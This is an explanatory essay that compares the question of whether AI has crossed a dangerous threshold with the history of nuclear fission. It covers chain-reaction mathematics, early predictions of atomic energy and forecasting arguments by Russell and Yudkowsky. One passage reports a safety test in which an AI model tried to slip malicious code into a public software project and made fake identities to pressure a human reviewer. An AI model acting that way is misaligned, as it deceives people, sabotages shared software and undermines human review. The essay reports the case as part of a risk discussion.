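# Judging whether a technology has crossed a dangerous threshold, by comparison with nuclear fission and other historical cases

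## What it means for a technology to cross a threshold

Some scientific discoveries make a new kind of destruction possible. The standard example is nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in uranium in December 1938, and it led to the atomic bombs of 1945. In early 1939, physicists had to judge whether this laboratory result made a bomb possible, though nobody could yet build one. In 2026, people ask a similar question about artificial intelligence (AI), which is whether it has reached, or could reach, a point after which someone can do harm on a scale that was impossible before.

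Well-informed people disagreed about nuclear fission in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, wrote as soon as he heard of the discovery that it might lead to large-scale energy production and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs", according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, at first seems to have doubted the discovery. The film director Christopher Nolan told Mecklin (2023) that Oppenheimer and two other leading physicists apparently read the news from Germany, went to a blackboard and wrote out a mistaken proof that the nucleus could not split.

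*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) calls comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. The popular phrase "Oppenheimer moment" is a few years old. In July 2023, Christopher Nolan said that leading AI researchers were using it to describe the present, according to Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*. *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark on 31 July 2026. On 23 August, the historian Garton Ash (2026) wrote in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima might not bring humankind together to control AI. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old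 problem about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. Soon afterwards, on 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with proving the hypothesis.

In these remarks, Nolan's researchers were thinking about the responsibilities of scientists, Garton Ash about the political shock that follows a catastrophe, and Wang about the difficulty of an intellectual task. Tallarita's *Why would anyone build it?* (2026) uses the bomb to understand why people build what they believe to be extremely dangerous. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) carried the statement on 27 November that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but the article concerns proofs and physics, and it means a threshold in research. Even if all these people are right, their remarks don't establish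 whether AI has made a new kind of destruction possible, or for whom.

The AI in question is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, or an agent. Developers train a model rather than write it line by line, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program produces good output on very large amounts of text and other data. A model by itself answers a request. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a computer on which it can run code, and lets it take many steps towards a goal without approval for each. Garton Ash gives an example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to press a human reviewer into approving it. The line between a tool and an actor is less clear for agents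 than it was for uranium in 1939.

### Possibility, capability and access

A technology crosses the threshold of possibility when a result shows that a destructive use can work in principle. It crosses the threshold of capability when at least one actor can carry out that use, and the threshold of access when many actors can, including small groups. For fission, these thresholds are years apart.

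Splitting one nucleus releases far too little energy for a weapon. In a bomb, each split must cause others, and the obvious way for that to happen was through neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nucleus. Szilard therefore wanted to know at once whether a uranium nucleus released neutrons when it split. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn at Columbia University, Enrico Fermi's group in the same building, and a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie all found that it did, releasing about two for each neutron absorbed. Szilard later recalled thinking, on the night he saw his result, that the world "was headed for grief", according to the Department of Energy.

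March 1939 is probably the best date for when fission crossed the threshold of possibility, but physicists still had doubts more than a year later. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the US government released in 1945, they did not know in the early summer of 1940 whether a chain reaction would work under any circumstances, which was still a question of possibility. They also did not know whether anyone could separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, on a large scale, or obtain the other materials in sufficient purity and quantity. These were questions of capability, which money, factories and time might settle. A reactor in Chicago produced the first sustained chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the United States crossed the threshold of capability with its test explosion in July 1945.

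More than eighty years later, fission has not crossed the threshold of access. Garton Ash points out that a handful of states kept tight control of nuclear weapons as they developed them. No small group has built one. Secrecy explains only part of this, since the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades. Fissile material is also scarce and hard to make, and states guard it.

The interval between capability and access could be much shorter for AI. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a company releasing a powerful general capability that anyone can use and keep improving. If a company trained a model with a dangerous ability and put it on sale without effective safeguards, buyers could have access to that ability on the day it first appeared.

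Whether a technology has crossed the threshold therefore depends on which threshold is meant. In the summer of 1940, it would have been fair to say that fission had very likely crossed the threshold for possibility, but not for capability or access. By the end of 1945, it had crossed the thresholds for possibility and capability, but still not for access. Confusing these thresholds leads some people to conclude that terrorists will soon have a technology because it can work in principle, and others to conclude that nobody can build it because nobody has yet.

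AI also differs from fission in that it has no single destructive use. Gibbons lists several that experts have proposed, including biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, market manipulation and the spread of false information. Each use has its own thresholds, and AI could be far past one of them while another remains a conjecture. A question must therefore also specify the harm and the actor if evidence is to answer it. One such question is whether a small group with no specialist training could now shut down a power grid using commercially available models.

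### Fission and the chain reaction

Isotopes are forms of an element whose nuclei have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Every uranium nucleus has 92 protons. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons, for a total of 235 particles, and the much more common uranium-238 has 146 neutrons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?* explains that only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235 and that the chain reaction does not work well in the other isotopes. Manufacturers therefore enrich power station fuel to about 5% uranium-235, and Smyth's list included large-scale separation for the same reason.

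Left alone, uranium-235 decays so slowly that half of it remains after about 700 million years. But a neutron from outside can split a nucleus at once. The two fragments fly apart at high speed, heating whatever they hit, and the split also releases a few neutrons. If some of those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the result is a chain reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full-Text Glossary* defines this as "a reaction that initiates its own repetition".

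Many neutrons never split an atom, because they escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. The reaction keeps itself going only if the neutrons released at least make up for these losses. A large lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons than a small one, because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. It varies with the isotope, its concentration and the shape of the lump, among other things.

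### The multiplication factor

Physicists express the balance of gains and losses as the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new events that each event in a chain reaction triggers. For a reactor, the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before.

Suppose each fission releases exactly two neutrons. Then k is twice the share of neutrons that cause another fission. If 45% do, k is 0.9 and the reaction dies away. At 50%, k is 1, and at 55%, k is 1.1 and the reaction grows. The March 1939 measurements therefore showed that a growing chain reaction was conceivable, but not that anyone could get one by keeping enough neutrons from being lost.

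The losses have several sources. In the University of Idaho's account, k for a reactor too large to leak is the product of four quantities:

- the number of new neutrons for each neutron that the fuel absorbs;
- the share of neutrons that the fuel absorbs, as opposed to the material around it;
- a small bonus from fissions that fast neutrons cause;
- the chance that a neutron avoids capture while it slows down.

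For a real reactor, k also includes the chance that a neutron does not leak out. Because the five quantities are multiplied together, small improvements compound. A 2% gain in each would raise k by about 10%, enough to take it from 0.95 to almost 1.05.

Below k = 1, the total number of events has a limit, and the limit is easy to work out. One starting event triggers k events on average, those trigger k² and so on, so the total is

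S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term, so S − kS = 1, and

S = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.9, one starting event yields 10 events in all, including itself. At k = 0.99, it yields 100. The same sum applies when new neutrons keep arriving from outside. *Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a Department of Energy training handbook, gives the example of a source that adds 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor with k = 0.6. The number of neutrons rises to 160, 196, then 218, and eventually levels off at 250, which is 100 divided by 0.4 (1 − k).

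When k is above 1, the sum has no limit. Each generation has more events than the last until something stops the growth, such as an operator inserting a material that absorbs neutrons, or the heat of the reaction driving the fuel apart.

| k | Average events in the 100th generation after one starting event | Total events if nothing intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 100 |
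| 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | no limit |
| 1.1 | about 13,800 | no limit |

These are averages, so a single chain can die out by chance even when k is a little above 1. How fast a surviving chain grows per second depends on how long each generation lasts.

Engineers call a reactor "critical" when k = 1. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criticality* describes this as the condition in which a series of fissions sustains itself in normal operation. The course notes *Chain Reactions* (2004) warn that the word does not imply a crisis.

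A small change in k can therefore have a large effect. Raising it by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the total by ten, and raising it another 2%, to 1.01, removes the limit on the total. An observer who sees only the output may think little has happened, but an estimate of k would show how close the reaction is to the threshold. Fission has this sharp threshold because each fission can cause more fissions, but a technology without such feedback can also become dangerous through steady improvement or falling cost. Whether AI systems that help build better AI systems have anything like a k is disputed.

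### Delays and comparisons

Two intervals help in comparing discoveries. The recognition lag runs from a discovery to the first informed statement that someone could use it destructively. For fission it was a matter of weeks, no doubt partly because Szilard had been thinking about neutron chain reactions since 1933. The application lag runs from the discovery to a working destructive use, and for fission it was about six and a half years. The difference between the two lags is the time people have to act on a warning.

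An analogy uses a historical case that people already know, the source, to infer something about another case, the target. Here the source is fission and the target is AI. Gibbons notes that analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. Someone who starts from electricity will expect a different future from someone who starts from Hiroshima.

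A reference class is a set of past cases that one uses to estimate how often something happens, such as how many of the discoveries that alarmed informed people led to a weapon within ten years. A single source case cannot provide this estimate. For this estimate, the class has to include false alarms, which are much harder to find in history books than fission is.

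## Warnings about atomic energy before fission was found, 1903 to 1938

Physicists saw the danger in fission within weeks of its discovery, partly because scientists and novelists had been predicting atomic engines and atomic bombs since about 1903, 35 years before anyone knew that a nucleus could break in two. It would be unfair to sort these people into prophets and fools now, because we know the one fact that nearly all of them lacked.

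A fairer way to weigh such a warning is to separate what its author knew from what they had to assume. Measurements had shown that atoms hold a great deal of energy, but the prediction that somebody would find a way to release it was a guess about experiments nobody had done. It also helps to check what else people predicted from the same facts, because one correct forecast is weak evidence for a line of reasoning that also led to several wrong ones.

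### A store of energy with no way in

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stayed slightly warmer than its surroundings, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) recount in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists received the discovery of fission. The same year Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked on radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, wrote that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly waiting for a suitable detonator. Rutherford joked to a colleague, who published the remark, that the right detonator might start a wave of disintegration that would turn the whole globe into helium.

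Soddy also saw the difficulty, telling his audiences that the break-up of one radium atom did not lead to another, whereas each part of a chemical explosive that burns sets off its neighbours. Radioactive decay therefore has a multiplication factor of zero, and nobody could speed it up.

In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells supposed that scientists would learn to control the rate of radioactive decay. Atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities in a war set in 1956. Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, which was only slightly early, as Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie made it early in 1934. The mechanism he imagined was wrong, however, since nobody has ever made radium decay explosively. Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences in April 1914 that every attempt to change the rate of decay had failed and that the prospect did not look promising.

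A second line of evidence came from weighing atoms. By Einstein's equation E = mc², mass that disappears in a reaction turns up as energy, and the factor c², the speed of light squared, is enormous. Francis Aston in Cambridge built an instrument that measured atomic masses precisely. On the scale he used, a hydrogen atom weighs 1.008 and a helium atom 4. If four hydrogen atoms could combine into one of helium, the missing mass would be

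4 × 1.008 − 4 = 0.032,

or about 0.8% of what went in. For a single gram of hydrogen, that comes to roughly the energy of 170 tonnes of TNT. Aston told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He mentioned the possibility that the reaction might run out of control and detonate all the water on earth, and judged it too remote to take seriously. As for people who wanted to suppress such research, he compared them to apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, did later power the hydrogen bomb, but no ship has run on it.

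By the early 1920s, physicists knew from two independent kinds of measurement how much energy atoms held, but they had no process that released more energy than they put in. The facts were consistent with almost any opinion about how long that would last. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that control of atomic energy might come soon or in a century but was inevitable. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it some time after travel to the moon. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, was convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". He supported his view with data. Aston's masses showed that only the heaviest elements would give off energy by disintegrating, and these make up less than 1% of matter. But Badash and colleagues point out that 1% of the earth's crust is a great deal of material.

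Rutherford was calm for a different reason. He wrote to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This is a decent argument against a runaway reaction starting by itself in ordinary rock, but it doesn't rule one out in purified materials arranged in a way that never occurs in nature. The argument turned out to be wrong even about natural deposits. In 1972 French scientists found that a uranium deposit in Gabon had sustained a slow chain reaction nearly two billion years ago.

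### "Moonshine"

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. *Lord Rutherford's Work*, a newspaper report of the time, described the consequences as seemingly boundless, and quoted Rutherford's reply that nothing of immediate commercial value had come of the work.

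His reason was that splitting nuclei took far more energy than it released. A proton with an energy of 1 million electronvolts (MeV) released about 17 MeV when it split a lithium nucleus. But a nucleus is a tiny target that repels protons, and Rutherford estimated that only about one proton in 100 million succeeded. An experimenter therefore had to put in about 100 million MeV to get 17 MeV out, a ratio of almost six million to one. For the energy released to match the energy put in, about one proton in 17 would have had to split a nucleus.

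Rutherford made his notorious remark about atomic energy on 11 September 1933, while reviewing the subject at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. According to *The Times*'s account, reprinted by the physics blog Backreaction in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he granted that a single collision might yield much more energy than the proton supplied. But he said that one could not expect a gain on average, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The blog calls this perfectly reasonable for proton beams, and compares getting power from them to running an engine on antimatter made at the particle physics laboratory CERN.

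Other versions differ in how much he ruled out. Badash and colleagues quote one in which he limited the claim to present means and present knowledge. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has "the merest moonshine" without any such limit, although it also predicts that the newly discovered neutron will be a very powerful tool of research. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cabled report in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, states that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine and doesn't mention missed targets. A 1939 biography of Rutherford has him saying that commercially useful control of atomic energy was not likely ever to come. If that wording is right, he went well beyond his calculation, which ruled out one method, because "ever" also covers methods that nobody had thought of.

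Some historians suspect that Rutherford did not mean his dismissals of atomic energy. John Jenkin, whom the Backreaction post quotes, thinks he deliberately played it down to postpone a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this view. In 1916 Rutherford said in public that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until mankind had learned to live at peace, a fear also mentioned in Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day bear on the country's security. But his private letter to Smithells was just as dismissive as his speeches. And in January 1936 he told a public audience that slow neutrons opened "new possibilities", if only someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. He is unlikely to have pointed out the most promising route to a bomb if he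 was trying to hide the prospect of one. It seems more likely that he disliked loose talk and had a small doubt about his own dismissals.

### Szilard's chain reaction without fission

Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he thought about it as he walked the streets, and that an idea came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. This addressed the weak point in Rutherford's calculation, because nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no charge, and the experimenter does not have to supply energy for each new projectile in a chain reaction.

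Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction perhaps came less suddenly than the story suggests. Badash and colleagues report that he first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles. Helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Rutherford knew how rarely either collision succeeded. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he was "thrown out of Rutherford's office", and this may have turned him towards neutrons. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau had a similar idea. When someone asked him about nuclear energy in 1934, he answered that all anyone needed was a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons.

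Beginning in March 1934, Szilard filed a series of patent applications in Britain that correctly described the general laws of a neutron chain reaction, including critical size. He had read Wells and did not want the idea to spread, so he assigned the relevant patent to the Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949.

What he lacked was an element that behaved as the scheme required. The patent's leading example was a two-step chain, in which n is a neutron and n₂ is a pair of neutrons stuck together:

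carbon-12 + n₂ → carbon-13 + n

beryllium-9 + n → beryllium-8 + n₂

Each round uses up one pair of neutrons and makes one pair. The multiplication factor is therefore exactly 1 if no pairs are lost, and less than 1 in any real apparatus, so the reaction dies out. It would also have released only about 3 MeV per round, against some 200 MeV for the fission of one uranium nucleus. Worse, a stable pair of neutrons does not exist. The patent also suggested that beryllium might give off two separate neutrons for each one it absorbed. That would multiply the neutrons, but knocking a neutron out of beryllium takes about 1.7 MeV, which the reaction does not itself supply.

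Szilard's hopes for beryllium were reasonable given the published mass of helium, which implied that a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to release energy by breaking apart. Hans Bethe later found that the published mass was wrong. In the meantime, Szilard looked for backers to fund a test of a large lump of beryllium or pay someone to work through all 92 elements. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". The Department of Energy notes that Szilard was also relatively unknown among nuclear physicists.

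Leo Szilard's last candidate for a chain reaction was indium. In 1938 he tested it himself at Rochester, New York, and found it unsuitable. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty that his patent should lapse because he could not make the process work. He did not know that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found evidence of fission in Berlin only days earlier. On 26 January 1939 he cabled London to ask the Admiralty to disregard the letter.

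Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks it was not a mistake to ignore Szilard in 1934. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that the other physicists were not fools and did not lack imagination. Szilard was asking them to presume a phenomenon that nobody had seen, and no experiment supported his guesses. Wellerstein thinks Szilard's patent looks visionary today only to a reader who ignores everything in it that was wrong.

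Szilard's admirers reply that his first application named uranium and thorium as examples of the unstable elements a pure neutron chain would need, and uranium turned out to be right. They add that the error about beryllium came from other people's measurements, and that Rutherford had speculated about multiple neutrons in 1920, so the idea wasn't eccentric. Physicists also couldn't have turned the idea down because of the patent's muddled details, since the patent was secret; they doubted that nature worked that way at all.

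The point about secrecy is good, but the point about uranium is weaker than it looks. Szilard picked out uranium and thorium because they emit helium nuclei, but so do many elements that are no use in a chain reaction. His answer was correct, but the same reasoning would have supported wrong answers equally well.

Wellerstein's verdict on the claim seems right, but a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have thought a chain reaction very unlikely and still considered it worth a modest sum to bombard every element, including uranium, and look for extra neutrons. Wellerstein himself says the plan was not terrible, though he doubts that Szilard was a good enough experimenter to carry it out and adds that Szilard meant to start with elements far from uranium.

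### Why nobody expected fission

Physicists were already splitting uranium. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons and found several new kinds of radioactivity. The group compared the products with uranium and the elements just below it, found no match, and suggested that they had made elements heavier than uranium. Much of the radioactivity they had detected came from fragments of split nuclei.

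In September 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack, who had helped discover rhenium, objected in print that Fermi should have ruled out all the known elements, not only the neighbours of uranium. She wrote that a heavy nucleus under bombardment might conceivably break into several large pieces, which would be isotopes of much lighter elements. This described fission four years before it was discovered, but almost nobody took up the idea. Noddack did no experiment to test it, did not explain how a nucleus could split, and had hurt her reputation with an earlier claim to have found element 43, which other chemists could not confirm.

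Noddack's case should be judged in the same way as Szilard's. She had no evidence that nuclei break up, but she had found a real gap in someone else's proof, and any competent radiochemist could have closed it in the laboratory. Of all the statements made before 1938, hers probably most deserved more attention than it got. It was not a warning, however, because she did not mention energy, chain reactions or weapons. Szilard had proposed a chain reaction without knowing about fission, and nobody connected his idea with her suggestion that nuclei might break up.

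Badash and colleagues write that speculation about splitting heavy elements "seems to have been absent" before the discovery. Noddack is a clear exception, but a single suggestion that her colleagues ignored does little to weaken Badash's explanation. In four decades of experiments, nobody had seen a nucleus give off anything larger than a helium nucleus. Optimists therefore imagined improving known processes, for example by speeding up decay or aiming proton beams more accurately. Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, responded to Rutherford's "moonshine" remark by calling the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Pessimists saw how far the same processes fell short and concluded that atomic energy was unworkable. Both groups were extrapolating from what they knew and did not allow for a new phenomenon.

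Scientists already had the other relevant knowledge before fission was found. Chemists had studied branching chain reactions since the 1920s, and the measured masses of nuclei implied that splitting a heavy one would release energy. When Niels Bohr heard about the discovery of fission, he exclaimed that he and his fellow physicists had all been fools.

### What writers on AI take from the story

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In his account, the release of nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day. He uses the story to answer AI researchers who dismiss the risk from machines more intelligent than people by saying that nobody will ever build one. In an article from the same book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent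 AI. They’re Wrong*, he objects to a report by AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible. He writes, "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity."

The history doesn't support the "overnight" in the anecdote. That September, Szilard worked out only which property an element would need. He then spent five years looking for an element that had it, found none, and gave up. Rutherford's narrow claim about proton beams was correct. But if he also said that useful atomic energy would probably never come, the first reactor proved him wrong within ten years, even though he knew more about the nucleus than anyone else alive. That is enough to support Russell's main point, that an eminent person's denial does not show a thing to be impossible.

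Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, begins *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. He expects no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He thinks experts will keep disagreeing about every sign until AGI arrives, because a technology can be two years away or fifty, and in both cases they don't yet see how to build it.

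Yudkowsky takes his evidence from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi doubted in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was possible, and ran one in 1942. Yudkowsky presents Rutherford as an expert who assumed that what was difficult with his tools would stay difficult. He writes that Rutherford was dismissing energy from "atomic fission", but nobody knew about fission in 1933. The error matters to the argument because a new phenomenon proved Rutherford wrong. Better versions of his tools would not have done so, since no improvement in proton beams has ever made them a source of power.

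Szilard's letter to the Admiralty supports Yudkowsky's argument better than anything Rutherford said. Szilard had expected a chain reaction more than anyone else and had looked hardest for one, yet he gave up on the idea in the same week as the discovery of fission, which made it possible. Experts were no better at judging whether usable nuclear energy was getting closer. In January 1936, Rutherford spoke of new possibilities, while Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed.

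One of Yudkowsky's readers offered a simple model of this. Suppose that a breakthrough arrives when a twenty-sided die comes up 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 rolls just before the roll that succeeds. Someone who says "20 more" at that moment has made no error. But the average hides a good deal. The chance of a 1 within n rolls is

1 − (19/20)ⁿ,

which is 23% for five rolls and passes one half at the fourteenth. A forecaster who honestly believes that something is 20 years off on average may therefore have to allow nearly one chance in four that it happens within five. Rutherford gave no such number, and neither did most of the people who disagreed with him. Real research is not a fair die, of course. The discovery of the neutron in 1932 surely improved the odds, and the trouble was that nobody could tell by how much.

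Events since 2017 have mostly supported Yudkowsky on the narrow question of signals. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* observes that people had proposed winning at chess or Go, passing a Turing test and creating art as signs that AGI was imminent, and that AI systems have since done these things without any general agreement that it was. This does not tell us whether the people who did not think AGI was imminent were wrong.

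Russell and Yudkowsky both use Rutherford and Szilard as an example, but an obvious objection is that we know about this pair because fission was real. Had uranium released no spare neutrons, Rutherford's remark would seem sensible and be little remembered, and Szilard would be an inventor whose patent didn't work. Wellerstein suggested to Grace that a visionary may just be "a crank who later turns out to be correct". Most confident warnings that come before the discovery they need are probably never borne out, although Russell, Yudkowsky and Wellerstein don't offer a count. Soddy's detonator for the whole earth, Wells's accelerated decay and Szilard's beryllium were all wrong, even though Soddy and Szilard were well informed and Wells had carefully read someone who was. AI has also had failed forecasts. In a MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter (2017) complained that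 AI had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive.

The objection does little to weaken Russell's argument, because one mistaken denial by an eminent expert is enough to show that such denials can fail. It weakens Yudkowsky's more. He writes that key technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they appear, and three examples chosen because they ended in surprise cannot support a claim about frequency. He concedes that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, and his argument that the feeling of distance carries little information holds without the examples. Rutherford's own record supports it. He dismissed atomic power in 1914, 28 years before the first reactor, and again in 1933, nine years before it, and he sounded equally sure both times. The tone of the warnings was also a poor guide to how close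 atomic energy was, since Soddy in 1903 was no less emphatic than Szilard in 1934.

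## From the discovery of fission to the bomb, 1938 to 1945

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the process that Soddy, Wells and Szilard had each tried to imagine. Six and a half years later, the United States set off a bomb that used it. We can date most of the steps in between to the day from letters, notebooks and newspapers, and so measure how long physicists took to see the danger, to agree that a bomb was practicable, and to build one. Many of them also told the story decades later. Their accounts are vivid but sometimes put events in the wrong order, so documents from the time are more reliable.

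### The discovery and its explanation

On the night of 19 December 1938, Otto Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with him on uranium until she escaped from Germany that July. He and Fritz Strassmann had been bombarding uranium with neutrons and looking for radium among the products. Chemists usually extracted radium from a solution by adding barium, which is so similar chemically that it carries the radium out with it, and then separating the two by repeated crystallisation. This time the radioactivity stayed with the barium. In the letter, quoted in *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985), Hahn wrote that they kept coming to the "frightful conclusion" that one of their products was barium.

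Barium has 56 protons and uranium has 92, and no process then known removed more than two protons at a time. Meitner asked Hahn whether he was absolutely certain. He had already written to her again, on 21 December, that he and Strassmann could not hush up the results, "even if they are perhaps physically absurd". The two men submitted their paper the next day and acknowledged in it that a series of rare coincidences might have misled them.

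To explain the result, Hahn then asked Meitner on 28 December whether a uranium nucleus might burst into barium and the element now called technetium. The masses added up, since 138 + 101 = 239, but the protons came to 56 + 43 = 99, seven more than uranium's 92. Barium's partner has to have 36 protons, which makes it krypton.

Meitner was spending Christmas in the Swedish town of Kungälv with her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, while the electric repulsion between protons pushes a nucleus apart. Frisch estimated that the two would cancel in a nucleus with about 100 protons. Uranium is close to that limit, so an arriving neutron could stretch the drop until it pinched in two. Two separate calculations supported this. The fragments, both positively charged, would repel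 each other with an energy of about 200 MeV. Meitner worked out from the known masses of nuclei that the fragments would weigh slightly less than the original, and the lost mass came to about the same energy. The mass of one proton is equivalent to 938 MeV, so the loss was

200 / 938 ≈ 0.21,

or a fifth of the mass of a single proton, from a nucleus of more than 230 particles. A chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts for each event, tens of millions of times less.

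Frisch told Bohr about fission on 3 January 1939. He wrote to Meitner the same day that the conversation had taken only five minutes, because Bohr agreed at once and was only astonished that he had not thought of it himself. Years later, Frisch remembered Bohr exclaiming that they had been fools, and mistakenly placed the meeting on the day Bohr left for America, which was 7 January.

The physicist George Placzek did not believe the explanation, and this pushed Frisch to test it. Fragments with so much energy should knock electrons off the atoms of a gas and produce large electrical pulses. Frisch saw the pulses on 13 January, 25 days after Hahn's first letter. He waited until 22 January to write to Bohr about the experiment. He later apologised, explaining that he had not thought it "so terribly important", since it only added evidence for a discovery already made.

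Frisch and Meitner had understood fission before anyone else, but neither thought of a chain reaction. Badash and colleagues report Frisch's later account that Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested the idea to him. Frisch concluded that fission could not release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, because if it did, uranium ore would not have survived in the ground. Rutherford had calmed his friend Smithells with almost the same argument.

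### Thirty-seven days to the first warning

Bohr had promised Frisch that he would say nothing in America until the explanation of fission was in press, but he forgot to tell his travelling companion, Léon Rosenfeld, about the promise. Their ship docked in New York on 16 January, and Rosenfeld described the discovery to a physics discussion group at Princeton that evening.

Szilard was soon in Princeton too, and on 25 January he wrote to Lewis Strauss, a New York investment banker with whom he had been trying to raise money for a particle accelerator. The Nuclear Museum's *Nuclear Fission* reproduces much of the letter. Szilard wrote that the physics department was "like a stirred-up ant heap", but that the people he had spoken to did not seem to have noticed that the discovery might lead to power production, which he thought would cost too much, and to atomic bombs.

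The recognition lag for fission was therefore 37 days, counting from Hahn's letter of 19 December. This overstates how long it took to see the danger, because Szilard wrote only nine days after the news reached Princeton. In his *Reminiscences* he recalled hearing it from the physicist Eugene Wigner early in January, but that date is probably a week or two too early. Szilard had already described a chain reaction in his secret patent of 1934, so he needed only to connect it with uranium.

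He was wrong to think that nobody else had noticed. On the night of 25 January, John Dunning and two colleagues at Columbia University in New York saw the pulses, unaware that Frisch had seen them twelve days earlier. "Here is real atomic energy!" Dunning wrote in his notebook. The next day he noted that if fission released neutrons, a self-perpetuating reaction might be possible, an idea he had had since the early 1930s. On 27 January he recorded that the group had agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet" because of what it might mean internationally. The notebook is better evidence than a memoir because Dunning wrote it at the time, without knowing what would follow.

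It was too late to keep the discovery of fission secret. Bohr and Fermi had announced it on 26 January at a small conference on theoretical physics in Washington, and laboratories there and in Baltimore confirmed it within two days. A reporter for Washington's *Evening Star*, who had dropped in by chance, put the news on the front page and told his readers that fission had "at present no significance" as a source of power.

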